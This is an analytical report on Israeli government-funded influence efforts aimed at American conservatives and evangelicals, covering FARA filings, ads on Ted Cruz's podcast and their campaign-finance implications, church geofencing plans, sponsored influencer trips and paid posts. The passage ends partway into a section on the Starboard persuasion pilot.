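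Copies of the advertisements would settle this, but the firm said on its Justice Department form that it had not filed copies of its materials. It also said it had not labelled them as coming from a foreign agent. The firm has not disclosed which users it was trying to reach on X. Many conservatives use X, but so do many other people, so the purchase alone is poor evidence that Israel was trying to reach conservatives there. Responsible Statecraft reports that LAPAM produced the advertisements on YouTube, in Breitbart, in The Daily Caller and on X, but nobody has matched a particular "Freedom Not Terror" video to any of the last three purchases.

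### Pitching guests and stories

Targeted Communications also tried to get Israel's case on the air without paying for airtime. Responsible Statecraft counted 48 contacts with Fox News, 22 with CNN, 13 with NewsNation and 10 with Newsmax. These totals match the combined logs from the firm's two filings, which cover 2 September 2025 to 8 January 2026.

A contact in these logs is usually a text message, an e-mail or a phone call. Of the 48 contacts with Fox News, 24 concerned television bookings. Another 11 were for "PR management", which could mean anything from sending a statement to complaining about a story. The firm pitched stories seven times, and the other six contacts were meetings or attempts to arrange them.

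The number of booking contacts does not show how many guests appeared. On 6 October the firm e-mailed CNN four times about bookings. It may have been offering four guests, negotiating the timing of one appearance, or being refused repeatedly. A single entry for Fox News covers bookings from 15 to 18 December, so one contact may have led to several appearances. The logs omit guests' names and subjects, so they are very hard to match with broadcasts. A producer who accepted a guest could still choose the questions and invite a critic of Israel to respond.

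According to the logs, all 22 of the firm's contacts with CNN were about bookings, close to the number for Fox News. The firm had 45 contacts about bookings with CNN, the BBC, NBC, Bloomberg, ABC and CBS combined, compared with 39 with Newsmax and Fox's national outlets, including its radio and business channels. It also pitched stories to the Los Angeles Times and to local television stations in Los Angeles.

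When airtime was free, the firm sought large audiences of every kind, as most public relations firms would, so the campaign was not purely conservative. Its dealings with Fox News and CNN differed more outside of bookings, where it dealt with Fox 24 times and with CNN hardly at all. This suggests a closer working relationship with Fox, which is unsurprising for a firm of Republican strategists. It does not show that Fox gave Israel more airtime as a result.

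Matthew Gorman, one of the firm's registered agents and chief communications officer of its sister company Targeted Victory, is also an NBC contributor. Responsible Statecraft found that NBC's Meet the Press did not tell viewers about his work for Israel. The logs record seven contacts with NBC about bookings, but not whether any concerned Gorman. David Sable, vice-chairman of the parent company Stagwell, wrote two posts about Israel on a Times of Israel blog while registered for the contract, and the blog did not disclose his registration.

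### The unnamed consultant

The second-largest recipient of Targeted Communications' money, after X, is listed only as a "U.S.-Based Consulting Firm". It received $500,000 on 29 October 2025 and $250,000 on 5 February 2026, although Responsible Statecraft dates both payments to 2025. It also seems to have received $552 on 18 February, perhaps for expenses.

The same list names the supplier that charged a series of $45 fees. Ben Freeman, who directs the Quincy Institute's programme on foreign influence, called it "very odd" that only this recipient was missing, and argued that the law requires its name to be disclosed. Neither Targeted Communications nor Targeted Victory responded to Responsible Statecraft's questions.

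The filing describes the consultant's work only as "Consulting". The consultant's $750,000 is almost sixteen times what Breitbart and The Daily Caller received together. If the consultant passed some of it on to other outlets or influencers, the conservative share of the spending could be much larger than the list suggests. But the consultant may equally have spent all of it on research or advice.

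### A Republican firm with a bipartisan parent

Targeted Communications has close ties to Republican politics through Targeted Victory. Most of the agents on the Israeli contract are Targeted Victory staff. Targeted Communications Global's (2025) ownership filings show that the company belongs entirely to a holding company whose board included Zac Moffatt, Targeted Victory's co-founder. According to MediaPost's *Stagwell Ups Moffatt To Oversee New Comms & Advocacy Division*, Targeted Victory works mostly for Republican campaigns, and Stagwell has held a majority stake in it since 2018.

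Stagwell works with both parties. In December 2025, while the Israeli contract was still running, it put Moffatt in charge of all its communications firms (Stagwell, 2025). One of them was SKDK, a Democratic-aligned firm that had also recently worked for Israel. SKDK had received $150,000 under a $600,000 contract, which it dropped the day after Sludge revealed that the work included a "bot-based program" to spread pro-Israel messages. SKDK said it had worked only on media relations. The team on the Targeted Communications contract was also politically mixed. Its members reported six political donations in the half-year to March 2026, including three through ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, and one through WinRed, its Republican counterpart.

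Targeted Victory's past and present clients include Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, and the Republican senators Tim Scott, Thom Tillis and Ted Cruz. Those relationships could be valuable to a foreign government. But Targeted Communications' logs for the Israeli contract list only media organisations, and the firm did not report sending material to legislators or public officials.

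## Advertisements on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas and one of Israel's firmest allies in Congress, co-hosts "Verdict with Ted Cruz", a podcast released three times a week. On 22 August 2026, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel is sponsoring ads on Ted Cruz's podcast. Is that legal?* reported that the show was running Israeli government advertisements. The advertisements promote holidays and probably involve small sums, but they matter because a share of the show's profits goes to a political committee that works to keep Cruz in office, and US law forbids foreign governments from funding American elections.

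### What listeners heard

Cruz's co-host, the radio presenter Ben Ferguson, reads the advertisements. In one, he tells listeners that Israel "isn't a destination; it's a revelation" and that every sermon that ever moved them now has an address. He urges them to start planning a trip and follow the "Visit Israel" accounts on social media. The passages that Responsible Statecraft quotes do not mention the war or any policy.

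The advertisements don't mention that "Visit Israel" is the public face of Israel's Ministry of Tourism. This omission seems minor next to the anonymity of the "Freedom Not Terror" accounts, since anyone who hears an appeal to visit Israel can guess that a tourist board paid for it. Listeners are much less likely to guess that some of the money could end up with a political committee. Connor Echols, who reported the story, addressed the missing FARA registration in an interview summarised in *The Kyle Anzalone Show guest Connor Echols* (Anzalone, 2026). He said that tourism advertising bought at a fair market rate often falls outside FARA.

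The advertisements are part of the "I Am Israel" campaign. *Israel Plans “Active & Committed Return” to Global Tourism Stage* (Parkinson, 2026) gives the campaign's North American launch date as 5 June and its budget as $10 million. But JNS's *‘I AM ISRAEL’ campaign launched to attract American tourists* reports the ministry's own figure as 20 million shekels, or about $6.9 million. The campaign has separate video series for general holidaymakers, Jews and Christians, and the "Verdict" advertisements are for Christians. Responsible Statecraft does not say which episodes carried them or how many there were, so they can only be dated to between early June and late August.

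Israel had an ordinary commercial reason to advertise, as only 22,600 American tourists came in May 2026, compared with 105,700 in May 2019. The ministry also hoped to improve the country's image. Its director-general, Michael Izhakov, said that the world sees Israel mainly through the news, that the campaign would present a different reality, and that every tourist "becomes an ambassador for Israel".

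### Whether Israel chose the show

The ministry listed iHeartRadio among the campaign's platforms, alongside Hulu, Disney+, YouTube and Meta. iHeartRadio belongs to iHeartMedia, the radio company that distributes Cruz's podcast, "Verdict". JNS's report on the announcement does not mention the podcast, and an advertiser can buy time from iHeartMedia without naming a show.

The oil company BP bought iHeartMedia advertisements by potential audience, National Review reported in 2024, and some of them ran on Cruz's podcast, "Verdict", probably because he has a large Texas following and supports the oil and gas industry. BP learned only later that its money was going towards a political committee, which company policy forbids. If a ministry asked iHeartMedia for churchgoing listeners, its advertisements could have ended up on Cruz's show in the same way. Software also handles a growing share of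 such sales. According to PPC Land, iHeartMedia expects about $200 million from automated advertising in 2026, up from $135 million in 2025.

Ferguson read the advertisement himself, which suggests the purchase was more deliberate than an automated one, because somebody had to give him a script. But the buyer may have wanted Ferguson rather than Cruz. Ferguson has two other programmes with iHeartMedia and could have recorded the advertisement once for all of them. A researcher could check whether the same recording ran on those programmes or on Christian podcasts unconnected to Cruz.

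The ministry's order to iHeartMedia, which would settle the matter, is not public. Responsible Statecraft does not name the agency that placed the advertisements. Cruz's ties to Targeted Victory might suggest that Targeted Communications Global was involved, but the latest payments it has disclosed for Israel date from March 2026, before this campaign began.

### Where the advertising money goes

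iHeartMedia cannot pay Cruz for the show because it lobbies Congress, and Senate rules restrict what senators may accept from such companies. It spent more than $4 million on lobbying in 2022, the year it took over "Verdict", according to The Texas Tribune. Cruz says that he volunteers his time. The money goes instead to the Truth and Courage PAC, which describes its purpose as ensuring Cruz's re-election. It is a super PAC, a type of committee that can raise unlimited sums from American individuals and companies as long as it works independently of the candidates it supports.

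The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, examined the contract behind iHeartMedia's payments and described something closer to a business partnership, though press reports often call the payments donations. According to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025), iHeartMedia, the PAC and Ferguson's company have jointly owned the podcast since 2022. iHeartMedia keeps a fixed percentage of the net profits, and the PAC and Ferguson's company split the rest equally.

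The FEC did not publish iHeartMedia's percentage of the show's net profits. If it is half, and Israel's advertisements added $10,000 to those profits, iHeartMedia would keep $5,000, and the PAC and Ferguson's company would receive $2,500 each. The PAC and Ferguson, who reads the advertisements, therefore both gain from them.

According to Responsible Statecraft, iHeartMedia has paid the PAC at least $1,738,000 since 2023. Most of that total can be traced to specific payments.

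| Period | Paid to the PAC |
|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | $416,097 |
| February to August 2024 | $545,338 |
| March to October 2025 | $425,794 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $91,945 |
| Total of these payments | $1,479,174 |

The remaining $259,000 or so probably arrived in late 2024 and early 2026, since iHeartMedia pays about once a quarter and the table has gaps in both periods. The amounts for 2025 come from a letter in which the FEC (2026) told the PAC that its running totals for the year were wrong but did not question the individual payments. One total was off by about $400,000. The San Antonio Current reported that the PAC corrected its reports the next day.

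The payments in the table cannot include money from "I Am Israel", because the campaign started in June 2026 and the last payment that Responsible Statecraft found was in May. Any money from the campaign would have reached the PAC in a later payment, which the PAC did not have to report until after September. That report would show only a lump sum from iHeartMedia, with no list of advertisers. The way Israeli money could reach the PAC is well documented, but nobody has shown that any of it did.

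If any Israeli advertising money has reached the PAC, the amount is unlikely to be large. The San Antonio Current reported that the PAC's share of profits from all the show's advertisers combined was less than $92,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and Israel was one of many advertisers. The Israeli-American billionaire Miriam Adelson gave the same PAC $1 million in 2024, more than iHeartMedia had paid it in total by August 2024.

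The PAC also spends on races other than Cruz's own. In October 2026 it began a seven-figure Spanish-language advertising campaign against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Texas's other Senate seat, according to *Pro-Cruz PAC launches Spanish ad campaign against Talarico* (Birenbaum, 2026). Money the PAC received in the summer or autumn could have helped pay for that campaign.

### Whether an advertising payment can become a contribution

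Candidates and political committees may not receive money "directly or indirectly" from foreign nationals, a category that includes foreign governments. Israel paid iHeartMedia for airtime, and iHeartMedia owes the PAC a share of the profit. The legal question is whether those two transactions together amount to an indirect contribution from Israel to the PAC.

Craig Holman, a campaign finance specialist at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Responsible Statecraft that Israel's advertising payments are not contributions to the PAC unless Israel explicitly earmarked the money for it. Without a formal agreement, he said, the money belongs to iHeartMedia, "with which it can do as it pleases". Israel also received advertising in return, and a buyer who pays the normal price for an advertisement has not made a donation, whatever the seller later does with the profit.

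Holman's description does not quite fit the contract, though, because iHeartMedia has agreed in advance to hand over the PAC's share and cannot spend that money as it likes. Every profitable advertisement on "Verdict" raises the PAC's income, and an advertiser who knows the terms can predict this without earmarking anything. The word "indirectly" would mean little if a foreign government could fund a committee by regularly buying from a business that the committee partly owns. By 2026, newspapers had covered the arrangement for two years, so an Israeli official or agency that looked into the show could easily have found out where the profits went.

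On the facts known so far, the case for a violation is weaker than the case against one. US law defines a contribution as something of value given to influence a federal election, and a tourism ministry that wants Christian visitors has an obvious other reason to advertise to a conservative Christian audience. Evidence that Israel paid far more than other advertisers would change this assessment, because the excess would look like a gift, as would messages showing that officials chose "Verdict" to benefit the PAC. No such evidence has come to light.

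Holman's claim that Israel "is exploiting this court-created loophole" goes further than this evidence. He blames rulings such as Citizens United, which treat outside groups as independent of the candidates they support. But exploiting a loophole implies intent, and BP's experience shows that an advertiser can help fund the PAC by accident. Israel also had little need to buy the goodwill of Cruz, who told Tucker Carlson in 2025 that the Bible had taught him that those who bless Israel will be blessed.

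Cruz, iHeartMedia and a representative of the PAC did not answer Responsible Statecraft's questions about whether the PAC had received or would receive money from the campaign. The article includes no comment from the Israeli government. Cruz's team has previously said that the podcast arrangement is legal and that he does not tell the PAC how to spend its money.

### The 2025 dismissal

The FEC had examined iHeartMedia's payments to the super PAC before Israel advertised on the show. In April 2024 two watchdog groups, the Campaign Legal Center and End Citizens United, filed a complaint about the payments, which then totaled $630,000. A senator may ask donors for no more than $5,000 each on behalf of a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *Ted Cruz’s Podcast Deal Appears to Violate Federal Soft Money Prohibition* argued that Cruz had broken this rule by making the agreement with iHeartMedia.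 The groups also accused the PAC of listing the payments as "other receipts" when they were contributions.

The FEC dismissed both allegations in January 2025 by a vote of 5–1, according to its case record, *MUR #8238*. It accepted that Cruz had attended one meeting with iHeartMedia, that his consultant Jeff Roe had joined further discussions, and that Cruz had signed a rider promising to keep hosting. But it found no information that either man had suggested how to divide the profits. iHeartMedia said that the PAC received a share because it had owned the podcast before the deal, and that the terms were standard among the company's more than 750 podcasts.

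The FEC rejected the complaint about reporting for the same reason. It does not count payments made for genuine commercial reasons as contributions, even when a candidate benefits. It acknowledged that iHeartMedia's money may have paid for the PAC's election work, but held that this did not change why iHeartMedia had paid.

The commission relied on fairly thin evidence: the complaint, a joint reply from Cruz and the PAC, and sworn statements from an iHeartMedia executive and a consultant to the PAC, all of whom had an interest in the outcome. "Verdict" began in January 2020, but the PAC did not register until December 2021. The commission's analysis does not explain how the PAC came to own the show, although that ownership was the stated reason for paying the PAC.

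The Texas Tribune's *FEC clears Ted Cruz of wrongdoing over podcast syndicator’s donations* and other news coverage at the time described the ruling as clearing Cruz. The ruling did clear him of the conduct in the complaint, but it did not address foreign money, which the complaint had not raised. The commissioners asked why iHeartMedia paid the PAC and had no reason to ask why a particular advertiser paid iHeartMedia, or whether that advertiser paid a normal price.

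The decision would still help the PAC in a new case. If its income from the podcast is business revenue, its lawyers could argue that no foreign government made a contribution. A complainant would have to argue that the ban on indirect foreign funding covers more than the ordinary rules on contributions do, or that Israel's own ad purchase was not a normal commercial transaction.

Nobody appears to have brought such a case since August 2026, and there has been no public ruling. A complaint could exist without the public knowing, because the FEC keeps its cases confidential until it closes them. The commission may also have been unable to act on a complaint, because it needs four votes to enforce the law. The law firm Perkins Coie counted two commissioners in office in spring 2026, with two nominees awaiting confirmation. In April, the commission's chair was still asking the president and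 the Senate to fill the empty seats (Broussard, 2026, *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*). The Justice Department can still prosecute campaign finance crimes, as Garrett (2025) noted in a Congressional Research Service report.

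## Sponsored programmes, trips and paid posts for evangelicals and young conservatives

Besides buying advertisements, Israel paid for a Christian television series, flew conservative influencers and journalists to Israel, and funded social media posts. A government that pays for a programme or a post is buying the content, while a guest on a free trip gets flights and a hotel and can afterwards praise Israel, criticise it or say nothing.

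### A television series for evangelicals

Between June and December 2025, the Israeli government gave more than $300,000 to Sar-El Media and Production to produce and promote a programme called "Insights". Sar-El officially represents Trinity Broadcasting Network (TBN), the largest evangelical television network in the world, in Israel. The Quincy Institute found that Israel picked the company for its "unique professional knowledge in addressing the Evangelical Christian audience". Several episodes of "Insights" are about Israel's military, artificial intelligence and drone industries.

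This is firmer evidence of paid content than there is for Salem, where the only confirmed purchase was advertising. But the money went to Sar-El, and the institute does not report any payment to TBN. It also gives no viewing figures and does not say whether the episodes named their sponsor. If they did not, viewers would have had little reason to suspect that a government had paid for a programme about drones.

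In September 2025 Israel paid a larger sum, $700,000, to Eagles' Wings, an evangelical ministry based in New York, for music festivals, advocacy events and trips to Israel for Christian influencers. The contract's stated purpose was to keep churchgoers and priests from "adopting pro-BDS and anti-Israeli positions" (BDS is the movement to boycott Israel). Israel earmarked $245,000 of the money for a week of lobbying in Congress.

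### The plan to follow churchgoers' phones

The largest known contract aimed specifically at evangelicals went to Show Faith by Works, a San Diego firm founded in July 2025. Its founder, Chad Schnitger, also directs California's Freedom & Faith Coalition. The firm registered as Israel's agent on 27 September 2025 with a plan for what it called the "largest Christian Church Geofencing Campaign in U.S. history".

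Geofencing targets advertisements at people based on where they have been. The advertiser draws a boundary on a digital map, in this case around a church, and selects the hours of worship. Software finds the phones whose location data puts them inside the boundary at those times, and can keep showing advertisements on them after their owners have gone home. The firm claimed it could reach about 4 million people this way.

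Most reports put the contract at $3.2 million, but The Forward's *Israel to spend up to $4.1 million on Christian PR campaign* gave a higher maximum. Optional extras may explain the difference. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians*, the plan covered California, Colorado, Nevada and Arizona, with additional budgets available for Utah, Wyoming and Texas.

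The filing named individual churches, including 32 megachurches in Colorado, according to Colorado Times Recorder (2025). One was Flatirons Community Church in Lafayette, with a congregation of 15,495. Shasta Scout's *Registered Israeli foreign agent has its eye on three churches in Redding* identified three more in that small Californian city.

The firm proposed to raise approval of Israel "while linking the Palestinian population with extremist factions", and its slides included messages against a Palestinian state.

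JTA, the Jewish news agency, reported that the firm also promised to recruit pastors to write opinion articles, produce television-style commercials and tour a trailer exhibit about the conflict with Hamas. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to pay US pastors a stipend to spread the word* covered the payments for clergy. The firm also said it would find social media influencers "to hire in exchange for favorable coverage". The Quincy Institute describes this as an idea the firm floated and names no influencer who accepted. The filing suggested the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry as ideal spokesmen. A representative for Pratt told the Wall Street Journal that nobody had contacted him, and Curry's did not respond.

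Pastors and congregations seem to have learned of the plan from the press. Canyon View Vineyard Church in Grand Junction, Colorado, called the plan "unsettling". The Christian Life Commission, the public policy arm of Texas Baptists, urged church leaders to sign a letter to the US attorney general. The letter asked the Justice Department to stop foreign governments from using tracking technology to send worshippers targeted messages without their consent.

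Schnitger replied that reporters had sensationalised a common marketing tool that "literally every person with a smartphone in America has experienced". The technique is common, but he did not address the Texas letter's objection to a foreign government using it on people at worship.

Schnitger later dropped the geofencing, citing "security concerns", and told the Journal that the budget had gone mainly towards a mobile museum, a trailer exhibit that was part of the original plan. The museum, called The Israel Experience, tours evangelical communities in California. Visitors can watch virtual reality footage of the 7 October attacks, play Bible-themed games, see a mock Western Wall and take home bookmarks with quotations about Israel from Ronald Reagan, Charlie Kirk and the boxer Floyd Mayweather. Schnitger also launched a Bible study course for Israel, called Hear from Us. He denies that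 the course is political, although a map in its sample booklet shows the occupied Palestinian territories and the Golan Heights under full Israeli control.

Show Faith by Works's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which covers the six months to 31 March, supports his account. The firm ticked pamphlets on the list of materials it had used and left advertising campaigns blank. Its only recorded contacts with the press were seven replies to enquiries from journalists at outlets such as Christianity Today and the Houston Chronicle. If the firm had pitched stories or recruited pastors to write for newspapers, the statement should show some sign of it.

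The firm received $2.3 million from Israel in those six months, nearly three-quarters of the $3.2 million, but reported spending $3.3 million. Its itemised list begins with runs of identical entries, including a $15,000 equipment purchase that appears twice, so it may have counted some expenses twice. If it counted every expense twice, it spent about $1.7 million.

The firm was still at work in June 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice received two more items of its material.

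### Trips for influencers, journalists and pastors

In June 2025, Israel's foreign ministry gave a $93,000 contract to Israel365, a group that promotes ties between Orthodox Jewish Israelis and American evangelicals, to recruit 16 social media influencers under 30. They were to come from the "America First" wing of the Republican party, where support for Israel was slipping. The Forward put the contract at $86,000. Either amount comes to between $5,000 and $6,000 per influencer, which travel alone could cost.

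The influencers, including Cam Higby, Lance Johnston and Xavier DeRousseau, met Israeli soldiers, a government minister and Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador. Johnston told the news site Jewish Insider that he had been "pretty anti-Israel before the trip" and was now "fine with sending them weapons". The ministry wanted this result, but this is one man's account and does not show whether his new view lasted or whether his followers adopted it.

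The ministry paid for similar visits by people with no particular link to conservative politics, at similar prices.

| Visitors | Amount |
|---|---|
| 16 influencers under 30, through Israel365 | $93,000 |
| Conservative media figures, through the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce | $120,000 |
| Influencers from Chicago, July 2025 | $77,000 |
| Influencers from New York, October 2025 | $75,000 |
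| Delegation of the actor and musician James Maslow | more than $52,000 |

Another influencer, who had been on an earlier trip, told the Quincy Institute on condition of anonymity that meeting families whose relatives Hamas had killed "kind of radicalizes you", to the point of wanting to "take them all out at all costs". The influencer called this a human emotion but not a good thing, and was unsure whether the hosts had intended it. After posting about the trip, the influencer lost 15,000 Instagram followers, though the institute does not say how many the account had. The risk of losing followers is one reason a guest might come home persuaded and still say little.

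A conservative influencer who knew about the trips told the institute that Israel usually covers flights and accommodation but pays no fee, so guests who deny being paid by Israel are "technically" right. Guests have no contract to post anything, but the host chooses the itinerary. Casey Michel, who has written a book on foreign lobbying, said that on such trips a government largely controls what visitors see and hear for days or weeks at a time.

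The $120,000 contract with the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce, which the ministry awarded without competitive bidding in June 2025, involved the conservative press most directly. The contract described the delegation as "prominent opinion leaders and influencers in the conservative media in the US". That August the chamber held a gala for American journalists and media figures. The guests included Chris Ruddy, chief executive of the conservative television network Newsmax, and the speakers included Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. "Now we have an army," Netanyahu told them, saluting "Newsmax and others who stand together".

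The Quincy Institute does not show that the $120,000 funded the gala, or that Israel paid for Ruddy's travel. Netanyahu's speech is evidence of how he saw his guests. To learn whether the hospitality affected Newsmax's journalism, someone would have to compare its coverage before and after.

The biggest group came in December 2025, when 1,000 evangelical pastors flew to Israel on a fully funded trip backed by the foreign ministry. They received military briefings and met officials, and their hosts told them not to evangelise. Mike Evans, who organised the trip, said it produced 30,000 social media posts seen by more than 20 million people, though those figures do not show whether the posts persuaded anyone. One Texas megachurch pastor who was invited said after seeing the itinerary that it felt "like an indoctrination trip, not ministry".

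### Bridges Partners and the price of a post

Israel has also paid influencers. Bridges Partners, a Washington firm, registered as Israel's agent in September 2025. The firm's filings describe a campaign called the Esther Project, with a $900,000 budget for June to November and 14 to 18 influencers. Columbia Journalism Review quoted the campaign's official purpose, "promoting cultural interchange between the United States and Israel", which gives little idea of what the posts would contain.

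Many reports put the rate at $7,000 a post, but no published document sets that price. According to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, the figure comes from dividing the $552,946 left for influencers from June to September, after legal, banking and marketing costs, by the 75 to 90 posts the firm expected. That gives between $6,143 and $7,372 a post. London Freelance Branch, part of the British journalists' union, rightly objected that this is not quite evidence of a $7,000 fee. The figure is an average based on a plan. A popular influencer could have earned far more per post than an obscure one, and the firm may have commissioned fewer posts than it expected. Divided among the influencers instead, the same money comes to between $31,000 and $39,000 each for the four months.

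Nobody outside the project has a full list of the influencers. Cleveland-Stout wrote in November 2025 that none appeared to have publicly acknowledged the work (*Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents*). The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen asked the Justice Department to make Bridges Partners release the names, as part of a wider dispute over whether such influencers must register as foreign agents.

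Without the influencers' names, it is impossible to tell how many were conservatives. The best clue is The American Conservative's finding that some of the project's first payments went to evangelical Christian consultants, one with links to Parscale. Several other consultants came from a network of evangelicals around Trump that the Israeli publicist running the project had cultivated for years. But the consultants may have been advising on the campaign or recruiting for it, and the people who posted may not have shared their politics.

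Netanyahu met about 20 pro-Israel American influencers at the Israeli consulate in New York on 26 September 2025, the day Bridges Partners filed registration papers. The Quincy Institute says it is unclear whether the influencers at the meeting were the ones working with Bridges Partners, though the shared date led people to assume so. Many influencers support Israel without being paid. Eitan Fischberger, who posted videos from the Kerem Shalom crossing into Gaza, told Columbia Journalism Review that neither Israel nor Bridges Partners had paid for his visit.

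The Journal found that one of Israel's contractors paid $4,500 in 2025 for "strategic marketing promotion" to a company owned by Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, evangelical influencers who post about marriage and prayer. The records contain no mention of posts, and the Rouses did not respond to the newspaper.

### Time's report and the Iran deal

On 13 July 2026, Time reported that Parscale had run a network of paid influencers for Israel, and that some of them had attacked Trump's 17 June interim agreement with Iran. The evidence that the network existed is much stronger than the evidence that it attacked the deal.

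Three people familiar with the campaign told Time that conservative influencers received suggested wording through private group chats and were paid according to the impressions and engagement on their posts, according to passages that Common Dreams reproduced. The work ran through connected firms that Parscale oversaw, owned or had created. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, who is active on X, said on the record that he had taken money to combat antisemitism online but never to promote a view he did not already hold. "It's more like a collaboration," he said. In the remarks that Ynet quoted, he did not name the company that paid him.

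Parscale told the Journal that he had hired no influencers for Israel. He is an investor in Influentable, a company that pays influencers for posts. His denial could be narrowly accurate if another firm did the hiring, or if Influentable paid people such as Yakoby for a different client. Time's sources or Parscale could also have been wrong.

The public filings do not resolve this. None of the recipients reporters have named from Clock Tower X's May statement is an influencer, but the statement would not show a subcontractor's payments to other people. It also predates the Iran deal, so any payment for posts about the deal could only appear in a later statement.

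According to Ynet, the allegation about the deal began when a senior US official monitoring online reactions noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted nearly identical criticism of the agreement, and concluded that someone was coordinating them. An unnamed intelligence official, quoted in Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026), described Americans taking a foreign country's money and trying to change the president's mind.

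Similar posts are weak evidence of who arranged them. Many pro-Israel conservatives disliked the agreement and did not need to be paid to attack it. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) described an open revolt on the day of the deal by presidential allies who saw the American concessions as a betrayal of Israel. People who feel that way copy one another's lines. Suspicion was also circulating around Trump a week before Time published, when Raw Story's *'The irony'* (2026) reported that Alex Bruesewitz, a Trump social media strategist, was complaining that the online argument over the deal looked manufactured. If officials and strategists were reacting to the same posts, their agreement adds little evidence.

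Clock Tower X built a website, thetruthaboutiran.com, to justify the war, and texts from Friends for Peace asked Americans how they thought the peace talks would affect global security. Neither amounts to an attack on the agreement. Messages from the group chats in the second half of June would be much better evidence, but neither Ynet nor Common Dreams quotes any from Time's article.

Parscale denied the allegation, telling Time that he had "never funded, organized or participated in any effort" to undermine Trump, including over the ceasefire proposal. He accused anonymous officials of making him a scapegoat. He acknowledged that one aim of his campaign was to keep young conservatives on Israel's side.

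Vice President JD Vance, who had led the talks with Iran until shortly before, discussed the story on Joe Rogan's podcast within days. He described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign to try to derail the negotiation" and said its paid influencers had attacked both him and the talks. He also said some Israeli officials wanted to keep the war going indefinitely. Vance cited Time's article as his source, so his remarks do not independently confirm it, though he may also have seen intelligence he could not discuss. His office declined to comment further to the Washington Examiner.

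Parscale replied through the same newspaper that there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration. He said his work had begun three years earlier, in response to hatred of Jews, and that he had disclosed all of it. Clock Tower X registered months before the war with Iran started, so Israel cannot originally have hired the firm to sabotage a peace deal, but Israel could still have given it new instructions later.

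Both men had political reasons to be angry. Parscale had once written in a since-deleted X post that his political committee gave $1 million to a campaign at Vance's request. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican critic of Israel who lost his primary after pro-Israel groups spent heavily against him, agreed that Israel was paying influencers. He also suggested that Vance was distancing himself from an unpopular war with the 2028 election in mind.

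Israel's foreign ministry did not respond to the Journal's request for an interview. The sharpest Israeli reaction came from an anonymous official, who did not address Vance's charge but complained to Time that Israel had paid Parscale "lots of money" to improve matters and "things have only gotten worse".

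## Starboard's trial of persuasion among conservatives

Three months after Time published that official's complaint, Israel paid for an attempt to measure persuasion directly. On 13 October 2026, Starboard signed a $500,000 contract with LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv acting for the State of Israel. Starboard, whose legal name is Olympic Media LLC, is a digital marketing firm in Arlington, Virginia. Shaw, who reported the deal from Starboard's filing of 28 October, describes a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot". Among other things, Starboard must give LDRS a figure called the "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", which Shaw takes to be the cost of changing one person's view of Israel.

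Starboard is trying to measure how many people change their minds, whereas Israel's other contractors have mostly counted impressions and video views. Whether its results are useful will depend on how the trial is designed.

### The buyer

LDRS is an Israeli unit of Stagwell, the parent company of Targeted Communications, according to *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows* (Kurunç, 2026). It is almost certainly LEADERS, the Tel Aviv agency that Stagwell announced it had bought in July 2024, along with its influencer-marketing software (Stagwell, 2024). Stagwell's American firms had worked for Israel as subcontractors of Havas, the usual middleman, but LDRS fills that role in the Starboard contract.

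Sludge's *Democratic PR Firm to Run Bot Army for Israel* (2025) reported that an earlier contract held by Stagwell's firm SKDK also included testing how effective social media influencers were. SKDK later abandoned the contract.

LDRS has hired at least one other contractor for Israel. Bimot Digital, also of Tel Aviv, registered on 20 November to send four to six trained Israeli debaters on a ten-day American tour, film their unscripted conversations with strangers on campuses and elsewhere, and cut the footage into short videos. Bimot's agreement specifies that LDRS is the paying party and "not the Ministry", and Kurunç notes that Bimot's filings do not identify the government body behind the money. Piro, the firm behind the AI-written think tank reports, however, named two officials it works with in its own paperwork, Eran Shayovich of the foreign ministry and Guy Getz, according to The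 Jerusalem Post.

All three firms call their work a pilot, which suggests that someone may pay for a larger version if the first looks successful.

| Contractor | Budget | Work | What the contractor promises to deliver or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piro | $900,000 | "Digital Storytelling Pilot" | Audience research and performance analysis |
| Starboard | $500,000 | 120-day persuasion pilot | Polling, sentiment analysis and a cost per "converted voice" |
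| Bimot Digital | $250,000 | Filmed debates with Americans | At least 80 videos, with a target of 10 million impressions |

Of the three, only Starboard has promised to put a price on a changed opinion.

### What Starboard sells

Starboard compiles and markets lists of conservative Americans. It says its database holds more than 25 million "verified" conservatives, equal to about a third of the 77 million people who voted for Trump in 2024. "Verified" could mean that Starboard has matched each person to a voter roll, or only that each person's e-mail address works. The terms that Shaw quotes do not identify the audience for the trial, but conservatives are the obvious guess, given Starboard's lists.

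The $500,000 comes to two cents for each name in the database, before the cost of interviews, so Starboard will almost certainly work with a much smaller group.

Some of the names come from Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, which Starboard bought in April 2023 and shut down the same day. PJ Media's *Digital Media Conglomerate Buys Conservative Social Media Site Parler* (2023) describes a writer who logged in to promote an article and found a press release in place of the network. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Starboard dismissed the idea of "a Twitter clone just for conservatives" as a business but called Parler's "large user base" part of an enormous opportunity.

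"Large" overstates Parler's user base, which Fortune (2023) wrote had always been small, even among apps for right-wing and libertarian audiences. Parler probably contributed only a modest part of the 25 million, and those records are now more than three years old. Starboard's website dates its sale of the platform to December 2024, but Fortune reported in December 2023 that a company called PDS Partners had just bought it, so the website's date is probably a year late.

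Starboard's political connections are also easy to overstate. Shaw's headline calls the firm a "Trump fundraising vendor", and the president's joint fundraising committee has paid it, but the sums Shaw mentions are in the thousands. Starboard has nothing like Parscale's history with Trump, and the list is probably more valuable to Israel than the firm's connections.

### Whether Israel bought space on Starboard's own sites

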